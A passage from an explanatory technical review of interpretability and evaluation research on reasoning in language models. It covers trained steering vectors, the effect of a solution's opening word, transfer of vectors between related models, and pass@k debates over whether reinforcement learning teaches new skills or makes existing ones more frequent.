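Sinii and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1,000 prompts from another dataset, Open-s1. In both models, supplying the favoured first word again reproduced a substantial part of the vector's gain.

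### Why an opening word can matter so much

Everything the model writes later depends on the opening. If A(x,c) is the chance of a correct answer to problem x after the opening c, the model's accuracy on x is

accuracy(x) = Σ_c p(c|x) A(x,c)

Training can raise accuracy by making the model better at continuing from a given opening, which raises A, or by making good openings more frequent, which changes only p(c|x). Supplying "To" as the opening changes only p(c|x), without changing the network.

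The effect can be much larger than in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made every answer from Olmo-3-7B, a base model with public training data, start with the same two tokens. The first was a full stop with two line breaks, and the second was the word "Okay". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained by reinforcement learning.

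They found this opening without using any correct answers. They listed 20 openings that the model was likely to write, sampled 16 solutions after each one on 30 training problems, and chose the opening whose final answers agreed most often. Reinforcement learning raised the probability of the opening from 0.14 to 0.65. The trained and untrained models differed most in their first two tokens and made similar predictions after that when given the same text. Training that started with the opening already in place added little.

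Longer solutions don't explain the result. The opening increased the average length from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but some other openings produced solutions about twice that long and scored below the model's ordinary answers.

Wang and colleagues traced the effect to the kind of text that follows such words in the training data. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples that Olmo saw late in pretraining. When the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and repeated the training, "Chicken" also became an effective opening. With that opening, the model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. Evidently, an opening word doesn't need a useful meaning if it comes before worked reasoning often enough in training.

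In Olmo, "To" leads to solutions that read more like a textbook than those after "Okay". Phrases that check earlier work appear in only 5% of the solutions after "To", compared with 97% of those after "Okay". The "To" vector in Qwen may similarly make the model write a worked solution where it would otherwise write something else. Qwen's training data isn't public, so nobody outside the company can trace the association in the same way.

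"Okay" also has to come early to help. When Wang and colleagues inserted it at the start of the first or second paragraph, accuracy was about 70%, compared with 38% without the word. From the third paragraph on, accuracy was only 23% to 30%, probably because the text already follows one kind of solution by then and "Okay" interrupts it.

Other experiments found a smaller role for the first word. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, produced 35% of that gain, raising accuracy to 13.2%.

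They then had the untrained model write the solutions but let the trained model choose the token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which happened at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain, so later choices contributed more than the opening did. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports a similar result. It also finds that putting a small share of the untrained model's tokens into the trained model's solutions brings accuracy back down to the base level.

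The two groups' results differ partly because their trained models differ. Wang and colleagues trained their Qwen model on MATH for 300 steps, while Zhang and colleagues trained on a different dataset and used the model from step 460. Longer or more demanding training could improve choices after the opening, so that the first word accounts for a smaller share of the total improvement. Zhang and colleagues also cut solutions off at 8,192 tokens, about a quarter of the limit in the Olmo experiments, which could reduce the benefit of an opening that leads to long solutions.

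A better first token also helps less when most first tokens work about equally well. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) compares a base model with an instruction-tuned one. In the base model, less probable first tokens led to fewer correct answers. The instruction-tuned model nearly always chose the same first token, although other first tokens led to about the same accuracy. That would explain why "Step" does so little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model family may matter too, since Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B among those they tried.

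The untrained model could already do the calculations behind the 11-point gain from "To" and only needed to begin its solutions differently. The word contains no information about the problem, and every correct step after it comes from weights that training didn't change. It would therefore be misleading to say that the vector taught the model to calculate. The solutions still contain real reasoning, though, and the additional correct answers are useful to users. Full fine-tuning also scores 14.4 points higher than the last-layer vector, and a first word can't account for that difference.

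### One more layer to pass through

A single vector at the penultimate layer does considerably better than one at the last layer. With sampling, it raises Qwen's score to 37.5% and Llama's to 20.1%, achieving 79% and 57% of the gain from full fine-tuning. Adding the last-layer vector without further training lowers Qwen's score to 36.4%. The gains from the two vectors don't add, perhaps because both vectors make the same openings more likely.

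Sinii and colleagues used path patching to find out what the extra layer contributes. Write s for the penultimate layer's vector and X for the unsteered state that enters the last layer. In its usual place, the vector changes the input to everything that follows:

Y = (X + s) + MHA(LN(X + s))
Z = Y + MLP(LN(Y))

Skip-Attention leaves the attention's input alone and adds the vector just before the MLP:

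Y = X + MHA(LN(X)) + s

Skip-Layer computes the whole layer without the vector and then adds s to Z, so the vector acts only through the final normalization and the unembedding.

They also tested the parts of attention separately, adding s to the input of one query, key or value projection at a time. Most of these patches left accuracy near the Skip-Attention level, above the untrained model's, so the vector must also have been present after attention.

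| Where the vector enters | What can respond to it | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its usual place | Attention, MLP, unembedding | Full gain | Full gain |
| Skip-Attention | MLP, unembedding | More than half the gain | About 70% of the gain |
| Skip-Layer | Unembedding | Lower, but still a gain | Close to the last-layer vector |
| One query or key projection | One head's attention weights | Little further effect | Little further effect |
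| One value projection | What one head copies | Full gain for one of four, little for the others | Little further effect |

Llama's scores allow a rough breakdown of the vector's 8.4-point gain. The last-layer vector gains 3.0 points and Skip-Layer gains about the same, so about a third of the effect reaches the unembedding directly. Skip-Attention keeps 70% of the full gain, which means that the MLP adds another third and attention accounts for the rest. These shares need not add up exactly, because each component responds to the sum of its inputs and not to the vector alone.

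In Qwen, one value projection closes the remaining gap. It may seem odd that attention can matter while the attention weights do not. But a head's weights a_tj at position t sum to one, so if u_j is the normalized state at position j and the patch adds s to each of them, then

Σ_j a_tj (u_j + s) W_V = Σ_j a_tj u_j W_V + s W_V

Suppose two earlier positions have the values 4 and 10 and the patch adds 3 to both. Their weighted average rises by 3 whether the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 (from 4.6 to 7.6) or equal (from 7 to 10).

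The head's output matrix W_O turns the constant into c = s W_V W_O. The value patch is therefore equivalent to adding the fixed vector s + c just before the MLP, and attention acts only as a matrix that maps s to c. The patches show little sign that the vector also acts through the queries and keys. A constant added to every key would cancel out completely if these models didn't rotate each key according to its position.

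This equality is exact for the patch, which adds s after the normalization. In its usual place, the vector is normalized with the hidden state, so its contribution varies by position. Sinii and colleagues tested whether this variation matters by training a new vector directly after attention. It reached 38.8% in Qwen and 19.9% in Llama, about the same as the penultimate vectors, so a constant that never enters the last layer's attention can do equally well. The original vector still depends partly on attention, because it loses some of its gain when it skips that step. The new vector could learn a sum like s + c from the beginning.

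In Llama, Sinii and colleagues found no single head that accounts for the rest of the effect, either when they applied the vector to one whole head at a time or when they applied it to all heads except one. They infer that several heads contribute together. In Qwen, one of the 36 projections they tested separately stood out. With only one training run per model, we can't tell whether another run would use the same value head or whether that head happened to suit this particular vector.

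Patching can test where an existing vector can take effect, but not what the MLP computes from it. It also doesn't show that full fine-tuning, or a set of vectors trained together at all layers, raises accuracy in the same way. The evidence comes from only two models and only from mathematics, where solutions have a conventional form that other tasks may lack.

The words that the penultimate vector promotes suggest what effect the MLP's response has. When Sinii and colleagues added the vector after attention in Qwen, "To" became more probable at the start of paragraphs. In one example, probability shifted from "solution" to "calculations", which they think may keep the model from ending too early. The vector also favoured line breaks, which often come before formulas, and the symbol that begins a Python comment, where the model can reason in words between lines of code.

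These explanations are plausible, but they rest on a few selected examples, and there is no test like the one in which the untrained model began with "To". Words that accompany better solutions don't necessarily cause them. Zhang and colleagues made their untrained model write "Wait" where the trained model tended to write it, and accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. Adding a constant to the logit of "Re", a prefix the trained model uses when it reconsiders a step, didn't help either. A similar experiment could raise the logit of "calculations" in untrained Qwen and measure accuracy on the same six benchmarks.

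## What the vectors in earlier layers do, and whether they transfer between models

A vector added at layer 5 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B can affect the computation in 22 later layers, while one in the last two layers has little of the network left to affect. Sinii and colleagues trained a separate vector at each of the model's 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, and tested them one at a time. With sampling, most of these vectors raise the average score on the six benchmarks to between 35% and 40%, compared with 14.3% for the untrained model and 42.9% for a set of vectors trained together at all layers. At most depths, a single vector of 3,584 numbers achieves 72% to 90% of the full set's gain.

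The vectors at layers 23 and 24, the two weak ones mentioned in the second section, reach only about 21% because of the normalization at the start of layer 25. They are also unusually alike. The shift that layer 23's vector causes one layer later has a cosine of 0.68 with layer 24's vector, the highest value for any pair of neighbours. The shift from layer 24's vector has a cosine of only 0.17 with layer 25's vector. The effects of earlier vectors pass through the same normalization, but they probably survive it because the layers in between have already responded to those vectors.

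### Sampling hides part of what one vector can do

With greedy decoding, several middle layers do as well as the full set. The table gives separate averages over all six benchmarks and over the three large ones (MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench).

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, greedy decoding | All six | Three large ones |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 24.8 | 27.7 |
| Vector at layer 0 | 37.4 | 48.3 |
| Vector at layer 12 | 42.8 | 51.1 |
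| Vector at layer 14 | 43.3 | 51.7 |
| Vector at layer 15 | 43.9 | 51.2 |
| Vector at layer 17 | 42.7 | 51.8 |
| Vector at layer 23 | 31.4 | 34.3 |
| Vector at layer 24 | 33.4 | 38.3 |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.6 | 51.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 46.0 | 52.7 |

Four single vectors score higher than the full set across the six benchmarks, but I don't think this is strong evidence that they are better. The four vectors are the best of 28 attempts, and layer 15's lead comes mainly from AMC23, where it solves about four more of the 40 problems. It is safer to conclude that the four vectors match the full set, as they do on the larger benchmarks.

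Sinii and colleagues infer that a single vector changes the right mechanisms but can't reduce the entropy of the next-token distribution enough, so the model still draws too many unlikely tokens. Small differences in the chance of drawing a bad token add up over a long solution. If each of 500 tokens had a 0.1% chance of ruining the solution, 39% of solutions would fail for that reason alone, and halving the chance would cut the failures to 22%. The scores fit this explanation. With only layer 14's vector, the score drops from 43.3% to about 40% when the model samples, whereas with the full set of vectors it barely changes.

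In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the late vectors seem to do little except make sampling less erratic. The single vectors at layers 23 to 30 average 21.2% with sampling, 9.5 points above the untrained model, but their greedy decoding average of 22.6% is only about 1 point above it. The middle layers do more. With greedy decoding, the layer 10 vector reaches 26.6%, compared with 21.5% for the untrained model and 28.4% for full fine-tuning, so it recovers 74% of the gain from full fine-tuning.

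Sinii and colleagues also combined vectors they had trained separately. In Qwen, the vectors from layers 14, 16 and 25 each score only about 40% alone, but adding layer 25's to either of the others nearly reaches the full set's 42.9% with sampling. Vectors from neighbouring layers often do worse together than the better one does alone. Perhaps they make much the same change, so using both overshoots, because training set each vector's length for use alone. In Llama, most pairs bring no improvement or do harm, and none matches the full set.

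### How the effect of an early vector travels

If reasoning depended on one direction in the hidden state, an early vector might simply set that direction and the later layers would carry it along. Sinii and colleagues tested this by running the model with and without the vector from layer k and measuring the difference at a later layer l:

Δ_{k→l}(t) = h_{l,t} (with s_k) − h_{l,t} (without s_k)

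At layer k, the difference is s_k for every token t. After that, attention and the MLPs respond to the vector in ways that vary by token. The researchers compared each token's shift with the average shift over many tokens and with the vector trained separately at layer l. These are the mean cosines for Qwen's layer-0 vector.

| Measured after layer | Cosine with the average shift | Cosine with that layer's own vector |
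|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| 14 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| 25 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| 27 | 0.57 | 0.12 |

The first column of cosines shows that the effect of adding a constant vector comes to depend on context. By layer 14, most of a typical token's shift differs from the average shift. The second column is evidence against a single direction. By layer 25, the early vector's effect is no closer to the vector trained there than a random direction would be, since two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude.

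Yet most of the vectors have similar effects at the end of the network. Sinii and colleagues averaged the shifts that each layer's vector caused after the final layer, and most pairs of these averages had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. The last layer's vector is the exception, which suggests that the earlier vectors don't work mainly by directly promoting the same tokens as it does.

Two shifts can be nearly orthogonal in the middle of the network and still have similar effects on the output, because later layers may use only a small part of each shift. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers and the rest of the network uses only the first. The shifts (1, 0) and (1, 5) then have the same effect, although their cosine similarity is only about 0.2. Similarly, an early vector could produce a large shift of which only a small part affects the output.

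The similarity at the output is also limited because it concerns only averages. The layer-0 vector's cosine of 0.57 after layer 27 implies that the average direction accounts for only about a third of the squared length of a typical shift. The rest depends on the token and could matter most for the mathematics. Random vectors of the same length would be a useful control, since hidden states often have a few dominant dimensions that almost any disturbance might move.

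In another control, Sinii and colleagues tested whether a layer has many equally good directions. They trained three vectors at layers 14 and 15, each at right angles to the others, and accuracy fell with every additional vector. They contrast this with a 2024 result by Jacob and Turner, who reported more than 800 "orthogonal" vectors that make a model write code. For mathematical reasoning, one layer seems to have few useful constant shifts, and the first vector captures most of their value. The shift arriving from an early layer can avoid this limit because it varies from token to token.

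### Reading words from the vectors

In their first paper, Sinii and colleagues gave a more intuitive account of what the vectors do. They applied the logit lens to vectors trained together on GSM8K at all layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each layer, they took the 50 tokens with the highest cosine similarity and asked GPT-o3, a language model from OpenAI, to translate them and sort them into topics.

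| Layer | Examples of tokens | Suggested role |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | "tostring", "ComponentFixture", ".SQL" | Structure shared by code and formal mathematics |
| 2 | "Antonio", "Pelosi", "Switzerland" | Names of people and places in word problems |
| 17 | "correctness", "precision", "confirmation", "derive" | Checking each step |
| 30 | "because", "therefore", "however", in several languages | Linking statements together |

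There is only thin evidence that the model recognizes the setting, checks its steps and then connects them, though this sounds like a sensible plan. Even a random vector has 50 closest tokens, and a language model asked to find topics in a list will usually find some. "Pelosi" and "Switzerland" also seem an odd match for grade-school problems about apples and wages, and quite different words could easily be given an equally plausible story. Giving GPT-o3 the closest tokens of both trained and random vectors, without labels, would show how much of the pattern comes from the sorting.

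There is also no causal check. If layer 17's vector makes the model verify its work, removing it should reduce the number of checks in the solutions and lower accuracy most on problems where checking helps. Sinii and colleagues also acknowledge that the logit lens leaves out everything later layers do to the signal. For the vector at layer 2, that means 29 layers. In the persistence test, vectors trained at very different depths shifted the final state in similar ways on average, so different word lists at layers 2 and 17 need not mean different effects on the text.

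The reading is most credible at layer 30, which has only one layer after it. Connectives could also plausibly change the course of a solution. But even there, only about a third of the gain from Llama's separately trained vector came directly through the unembedding.

### When the strength can vary

A constant vector doesn't show where in a solution it matters. Sinii and colleagues therefore also trained a rank-1 LoRA on the MLP's output matrix at a single layer, with everything else frozen. This amounts to a steering vector whose strength depends on the token (see the second section). It did better than the constant vector at every layer, and at each of the first 20 layers it matched the full set of constant vectors. The LoRA has about 22,500 parameters in this model, less than a quarter as many as the full set, so varying the strength by token seems to help more than acting at every layer.

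The researchers recorded the strength at each token over 100 examples and had a language model describe what made it large. The early layers responded mostly to formatting and the markers that divide a solution into steps, while later layers responded more to the content of the reasoning. The strength also depended on a token's position. At layer 15, it was negative on words such as "proceed" and "therefore" in the instructions and the final answer, but positive on "when" and "which" inside the reasoning.

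These descriptions also come from a language model, but they are easier to test than the word groups because anyone can use a description to predict where the LoRA's strength will be high in new text, then run the LoRA and count how often the prediction is right. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) studies the same kind of adapter and also finds interpretable signals in it.

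### Using one model's vectors in another

A vector trained for one model fits any other with the same number of dimensions, and a full set also needs the same number of layers. Sinii and colleagues exchanged full sets between the base, instruction-tuned and mathematics versions of two Qwen2.5 models, and between the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The share of the gain that transfers is

T = (D − B) / (V − B)

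where B is the recipient's untrained score, V its score with its own vectors and D its score with the donor's. The table gives average accuracy over the six benchmarks with sampling, and T in brackets.

| Recipient | Untrained | Own vectors | From base | From instruct | From math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5 | 22.7 | – | 9.0 (0.38) | 7.6 (0.32) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 13.4 | 23.8 | 23.2 (0.94) | – | 16.6 (0.31) |
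| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 11.3 | 34.1 | 19.5 (0.36) | 16.1 (0.21) | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 | 36.4 | – | 20.8 (0.36) | 30.0 (0.74) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.8 | 38.9 | 37.5 (0.55) | – | 34.8 (−0.34) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3 | 42.8 | 23.4 (0.32) | 15.8 (0.05) | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 9.2 | – | 3.2 (0.28) | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, R1 template | 3.3 | 21.8 | 17.0 (0.74) | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen template | 11.8 | 26.1 | 11.7 (−0.01) | – | – |

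Transfer works best from Qwen2.5-1.5B to its instruction-tuned version, which gains 94% as much from the base model's vectors as from its own. It works worst from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the vectors lower the score and T is −0.34. The loss is only about one point, but T is measured relative to the 3.1 points that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gains from its own vectors. The values of T for Qwen2.5-7B as a recipient are uncertain, because its untrained score varied by nearly 6 points between evaluation seeds.

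The base model's vectors give the instruction-tuned 1.5B model almost all of the possible gain, but the instruction-tuned model's vectors give the base model only 38%. One plausible reason is that the base model has more to learn, including how to answer in the required form. Its vectors would then contain most of what the instruction-tuned model needs, but the instruction-tuned model's vectors would lack what only the base model had to learn.

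In the Llama results, the effect of transferred vectors depends on the prompt template. With the R1 template, the base model's vectors raise the instruction-tuned model from 3.3% to 17.0%. With the Qwen template, which Sinii and colleagues used for this model in their main experiments, the same vectors have no effect. The researchers suggest that vectors trained with one template have no effect with another, and they are surprised that the transferred vectors do no harm. But the R1 template suits this model badly. Switching to the Qwen template without any vectors raises its score to 11.8%, so 8.5 of the 13.7 points gained by transfer could come from compensating for the R1 template.

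The September 2025 version of the paper called the results mixed, but took the successful transfers as a sign that fine-tuning largely preserves directions associated with strong reasoning. The successful transfers show that related models have hidden states similar enough for the same shift to be useful in both, as expected when one model began as a copy of the other. This isn't enough to establish that the shift carries reasoning skill, because better formatting and less erratic sampling would also raise these scores. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vectors transferred from Qwen2.5-7B add 9.1 points, less than the 11.2 points the untrained model gains from having its answers start with "To".

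### Comparing reasoning directions found in other ways

Other researchers have started from a visible behaviour and looked for the corresponding direction in the network. The contrastive vectors from the first section, which control backtracking and expressions of uncertainty, came from models already trained to reason at length. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such a direction exists before that training.

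The researchers had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by training Llama-3.1-8B on R1's solutions, write 300 solutions. OpenAI's GPT-4o marked where the model backtracked. The researchers then fed the same solutions to the original Llama model and recorded its hidden states at layer 10. The vector is the average state in a window about 8 to 13 tokens before a backtracking sentence, minus the average state in the same window before all sentences. The window usually covers the start of the previous sentence, so the vector reflects something that precedes backtracking rather than the word "wait" itself.

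Adding this vector to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. A vector computed in the same way from the distilled model's own states had about the same effect, and the two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. But neither vector made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents some concept that comes before backtracking, and that fine-tuning taught the model to use it.

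Ward, Lin and colleagues found that the vector had a clearly larger effect than the others they tested, including the average hidden state and vectors for deduction and for restating the problem. Random noise also produced some extra "wait" tokens, so part of the behaviour is easy to trigger. The direction isn't a reliable sign of backtracking, because it is present in much of the text and the model sometimes backtracks without it. In a post on the forum LessWrong, they write that they don't know which concept the direction represents, and that their attempts to link it to uncertainty were inconclusive.

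In this study, the vector from the base model's layer 10 was effective even though it had no notable alignment with "wait" or "but" in the unembedding. Vectors from later layers did align with such words but were less effective. The logit lens can therefore miss what a vector in an early layer does, even when the vector changes how often one particular word appears.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild a whole reasoning model from its base model. They averaged the reasoning model's hidden states over each sentence of its solutions and trained a sparse autoencoder on these averages. A sparse autoencoder is a network that describes each hidden state using only a few of its learned features. This one had 5 to 15 features and sorted the sentences into broad types of reasoning step. For each type, they trained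 a vector in the base model to make its next token match the reasoning model's wherever the two disagreed.

The resulting hybrid writes a solution in four steps:

1. The base model and the reasoning model each predict the next token.
2. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
3. If they disagree, the autoencoder reads the reasoning model's hidden state and picks a type of step.
4. The hybrid adds the vector for that type to the base model, which then chooses the token.

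Venhoff and colleagues tested nine pairs of models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and other held-out MATH problems. For the four reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning alone, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap between base and reasoning model, while steering only about 5% to 12% of tokens. For the four that had learned from another model's solutions, the hybrids recovered about 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, whereas learning from another model's solutions adds new ones.

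The contrast between 76% and 11% is the most persuasive part, since the method was the same in both cases. The 76% by itself needs more caution, because the hybrid uses the finished reasoning model at every token to determine whether the two models disagree and, if so, what type of step should come next. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, letting the trained model choose a few of the tokens recovered most of the gain. The hybrid gets less help than that, since the base model still produces the tokens, but the reasoning model provides valuable information about where to intervene.

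Both studies include the distilled Llama model. Ward and colleagues found that it reuses a direction from its base model, while Venhoff and colleagues found that vectors in the base model reproduce little of what such models gain. Both findings can be true if the base model already had the direction but lacked the mechanism that turns it into backtracking.

Trained steering vectors complicate the idea that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to reason in a certain way. They are the same at every token, so they contain no explicit rule about timing, yet they recover most of the gain in most of the models tested. Any timing must come from the frozen network, which responds to the same shift differently in different contexts, so the base model may already encode much of when to reason in a certain way, as well as how. Some timing may still be learned, though, because letting the strength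 vary by token always helped in the single-layer experiments.

Sinii and colleagues cite Ward's study and the earlier work on contrastive vectors, but they don't report comparing their own vectors with those directions. Such a comparison is possible because their set for base Llama-3.1-8B includes a vector at layer 10, where Ward and colleagues found steering most effective. A high cosine similarity between this vector and Ward's would suggest that rewards for correct answers lead to the same concept that precedes backtracking. A low similarity would be harder to interpret, because vectors that point in different directions can have similar effects in later layers. It would be more informative to add each vector to the same model and compare how often its solutions revisit earlier steps, and whether those are the solutions that become correct.

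## What it means for a skill to be latent in a base model

When researchers write that a base model "already has" a skill, they may mean any of three things:

- The skill is reachable by sampling. If the unchanged model writes enough solutions, at least one of them will be right.
- The skill is reachable by a small change. Some small change to the model's activations or weights makes right solutions common.
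- The skill is present in parts. The model can carry out every step the skill needs, although it rarely or never puts the steps together.

Each of these definitions needs a limit, because without one almost any skill would count as latent. The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so with unlimited samples a model would eventually write any solution. A large enough change to the weights could teach a model almost anything, and every calculation breaks down into parts as simple as adding two digits. Anyone who calls a skill latent should therefore state how many samples are allowed, how small the weight change must be or how large the parts must be.

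A skill can be latent in one sense and not in another. Suppose a model knows nothing about geology and answers yes-or-no questions about it at random. If it tries a question ten times, it has a 99.9% chance of answering correctly at least once, so the skill looks latent if we test for it by repeated sampling. But no small change to the model will make it answer new questions reliably, because it doesn't know the facts.

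A model could be good at algebra but trained to stop after the first word of nearly every answer. If it wrote a full solution only once in a million attempts, a few hundred samples would not reveal the skill, but a small shift against the end-of-text token would restore its full solutions. Real models can behave a little like this. For example, without further training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 0% to 69% on MATH-500 when Liu and colleagues removed an unsuitable prompt template.

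Finally, a problem may need eight steps in the right order. Suppose the model can carry out each step but picks the right one only 30% of the time at each point. It then solves the problem in 0.3⁸, or about 0.007%, of its attempts, and 256 samples have less than a 2% chance of including a correct solution. Few people would call the problem solvable for this model, even though it can already do every step. If training raises the chance of a right choice to 90% at every point, the model solves the problem 43% of the time.

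### Pass@k

Most research on this question uses the sampling sense, which pass@k measures. If one sample is right with probability s and the samples are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k

If a base model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts, a single attempt will nearly always fail, but the probability that at least one of 256 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4%.

Researchers don't know s and have to estimate pass@k from a finite set of samples. Yue and colleagues use the standard method, which draws n samples for a problem, counts the c correct ones, and computes

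pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k that contain no correct sample. With four samples, one of them correct, there are six possible pairs, and three of these leave out the correct sample, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5. Putting the observed rate of 25% into the first formula would give 0.44, and this shortcut comes out too low on average.

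A benchmark's pass@k is an average over its problems, so a trained model can score higher than its base model with one attempt per problem and lower with many. Suppose a benchmark has ten problems and the base model solves each one in 2% of attempts. After training, the model solves six of them in 90% of attempts and never solves the other four.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 16 | 46 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
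| Base model | 2% | 28% | 61% | 99% |
| Trained model | 54% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The trained model's success rate on the first attempt is 27 times the base model's, but the base model overtakes it when both get 46 attempts per problem. The trained model could lose the ability to solve the four problems because, at a success rate of 2%, 72% of groups of 16 rollouts contain no correct solution and therefore provide no training signal. Updates from other problems change the same parameters and may make correct solutions to these four even rarer.

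A model may be able to solve a problem even if it fails in every sample. If the success rate on each of the four problems had fallen to 0.1% instead of zero, the model would still have a 23% chance of solving a given problem at least once in 256 samples. In general, n failures in n samples only make a success rate above about 3/n unlikely. That threshold is 1.2% for 256 samples and 0.04% for 8,192. Likewise, when a trained model solves a problem that its base model failed 256 times, the base model might have solved it in the next few hundred attempts.

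### What happens at large k

Yue and colleagues found the crossover described in the first section by comparing five base models, Llama-3.1-8B and four from the Qwen2.5 family, with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. They drew up to 1,024 samples per problem at a temperature of 0.6, using the same prompt for each base model and its trained version. On AIME24, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

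Those trained models came from different groups, so the researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems, and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
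| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

In the first 150 steps, accuracy on the test problems more than doubled while pass@256 hardly changed. Most of the drop in pass@256 came afterwards, when accuracy kept rising on the training problems but barely improved on the test problems. Five other algorithms also changed test pass@256 little, leaving it between 67.0% and 69.7%. The table is strong evidence that this training made few new problems solvable within 256 attempts, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning must make the model lose problems it could already solve. That loss may come from training too long on too few problems.

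Pass@k can rise when a model learns something new. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions stayed clearly above its base model across the whole pass@k curve, so the lack of a similar rise after reinforcement learning is informative.

Yue and colleagues also collected 16 solutions from the trained model for each of two AIME24 problems and computed the base model's perplexity on them. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token, so a low value means that the base model assigns the text high probability. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity, like the solutions the base model itself is most likely to write. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model already contains these reasoning paths.

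Besides relying on a small sample, this argument uses perplexity, which averages over every token, so a solution can have low perplexity and still contain a step the base model would almost never take. Suppose a solution of 1,000 tokens has a perplexity of 1.20, and we replace one ordinary token with a decisive one that the base model would choose once in a million tries. The perplexity rises only to about 1.22.

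### Lucky guesses

Pass@k for mathematics usually checks only the final answer, which a model can get right by accident given many attempts. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get 64% of the problems right within 1,024 attempts and nearly all of them within 8,192.

Language models don't guess like this, but a base model may still be more likely to reach the right answer by luck because its answers vary more. A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer has fewer chances to hit the right one. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of the final answers over 32 samples per problem and found that it was lower after reinforcement learning in every comparison.

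Yue and colleagues tried to rule out guessing in several ways. For each model, they took the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, those it got right less than 5% of the time, and read the solutions that reached the correct answer. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. For AIME24, they first removed the 12 problems that the base model sometimes got right when it had to answer without reasoning. Among the hardest of the rest, the base model had a sound solution for five out of six, not counting an ambiguous case, and the trained model for four out of six. They found the same crossover in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests and a guess almost never does.

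In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked the reasoning on a much larger scale and reached a different conclusion. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a sample only if both the chain of thought (CoT) and the answer are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with DAPO, an open-source variant of GRPO. They used a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to judge each solution several times.

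On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one and sometimes passed it, as in the earlier study. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024, especially on AIME 2025, where memorized answers are unlikely. So when the reasoning must be sound, the trained model can solve some problems that the base model did not solve in 1,024 samples. The advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model soon found sound solutions too, and there was none on Minerva. Wen and colleagues think that the training data, which had only whole-number answers, didn't suit Minerva's many physics problems.

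These results depend on the judge. It was trained on a large reasoning model's solutions, so it could be more likely to accept long, explicit solutions than the shorter ones a base model usually writes. Wen and colleagues applied three rules, accepting a solution if any, most or all of the judgments were positive, and they checked some of the hardest cases by hand. These measures handle random errors better than they handle a consistent preference for one style. The results also seem to conflict with Yue and colleagues' reading of AIME24 solutions, which found at least one sound solution for most of the hard problems the base model solved. But Yue and colleagues checked only six problems and a smaller model.

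Wen and colleagues also offer a theorem on why a reward for answers alone should improve reasoning. Let c be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. The mean reward is cα + (1 − c)β. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the expected advantages are

sound reasoning: (1 − c)(α − β)
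unsound reasoning: −c(α − β)

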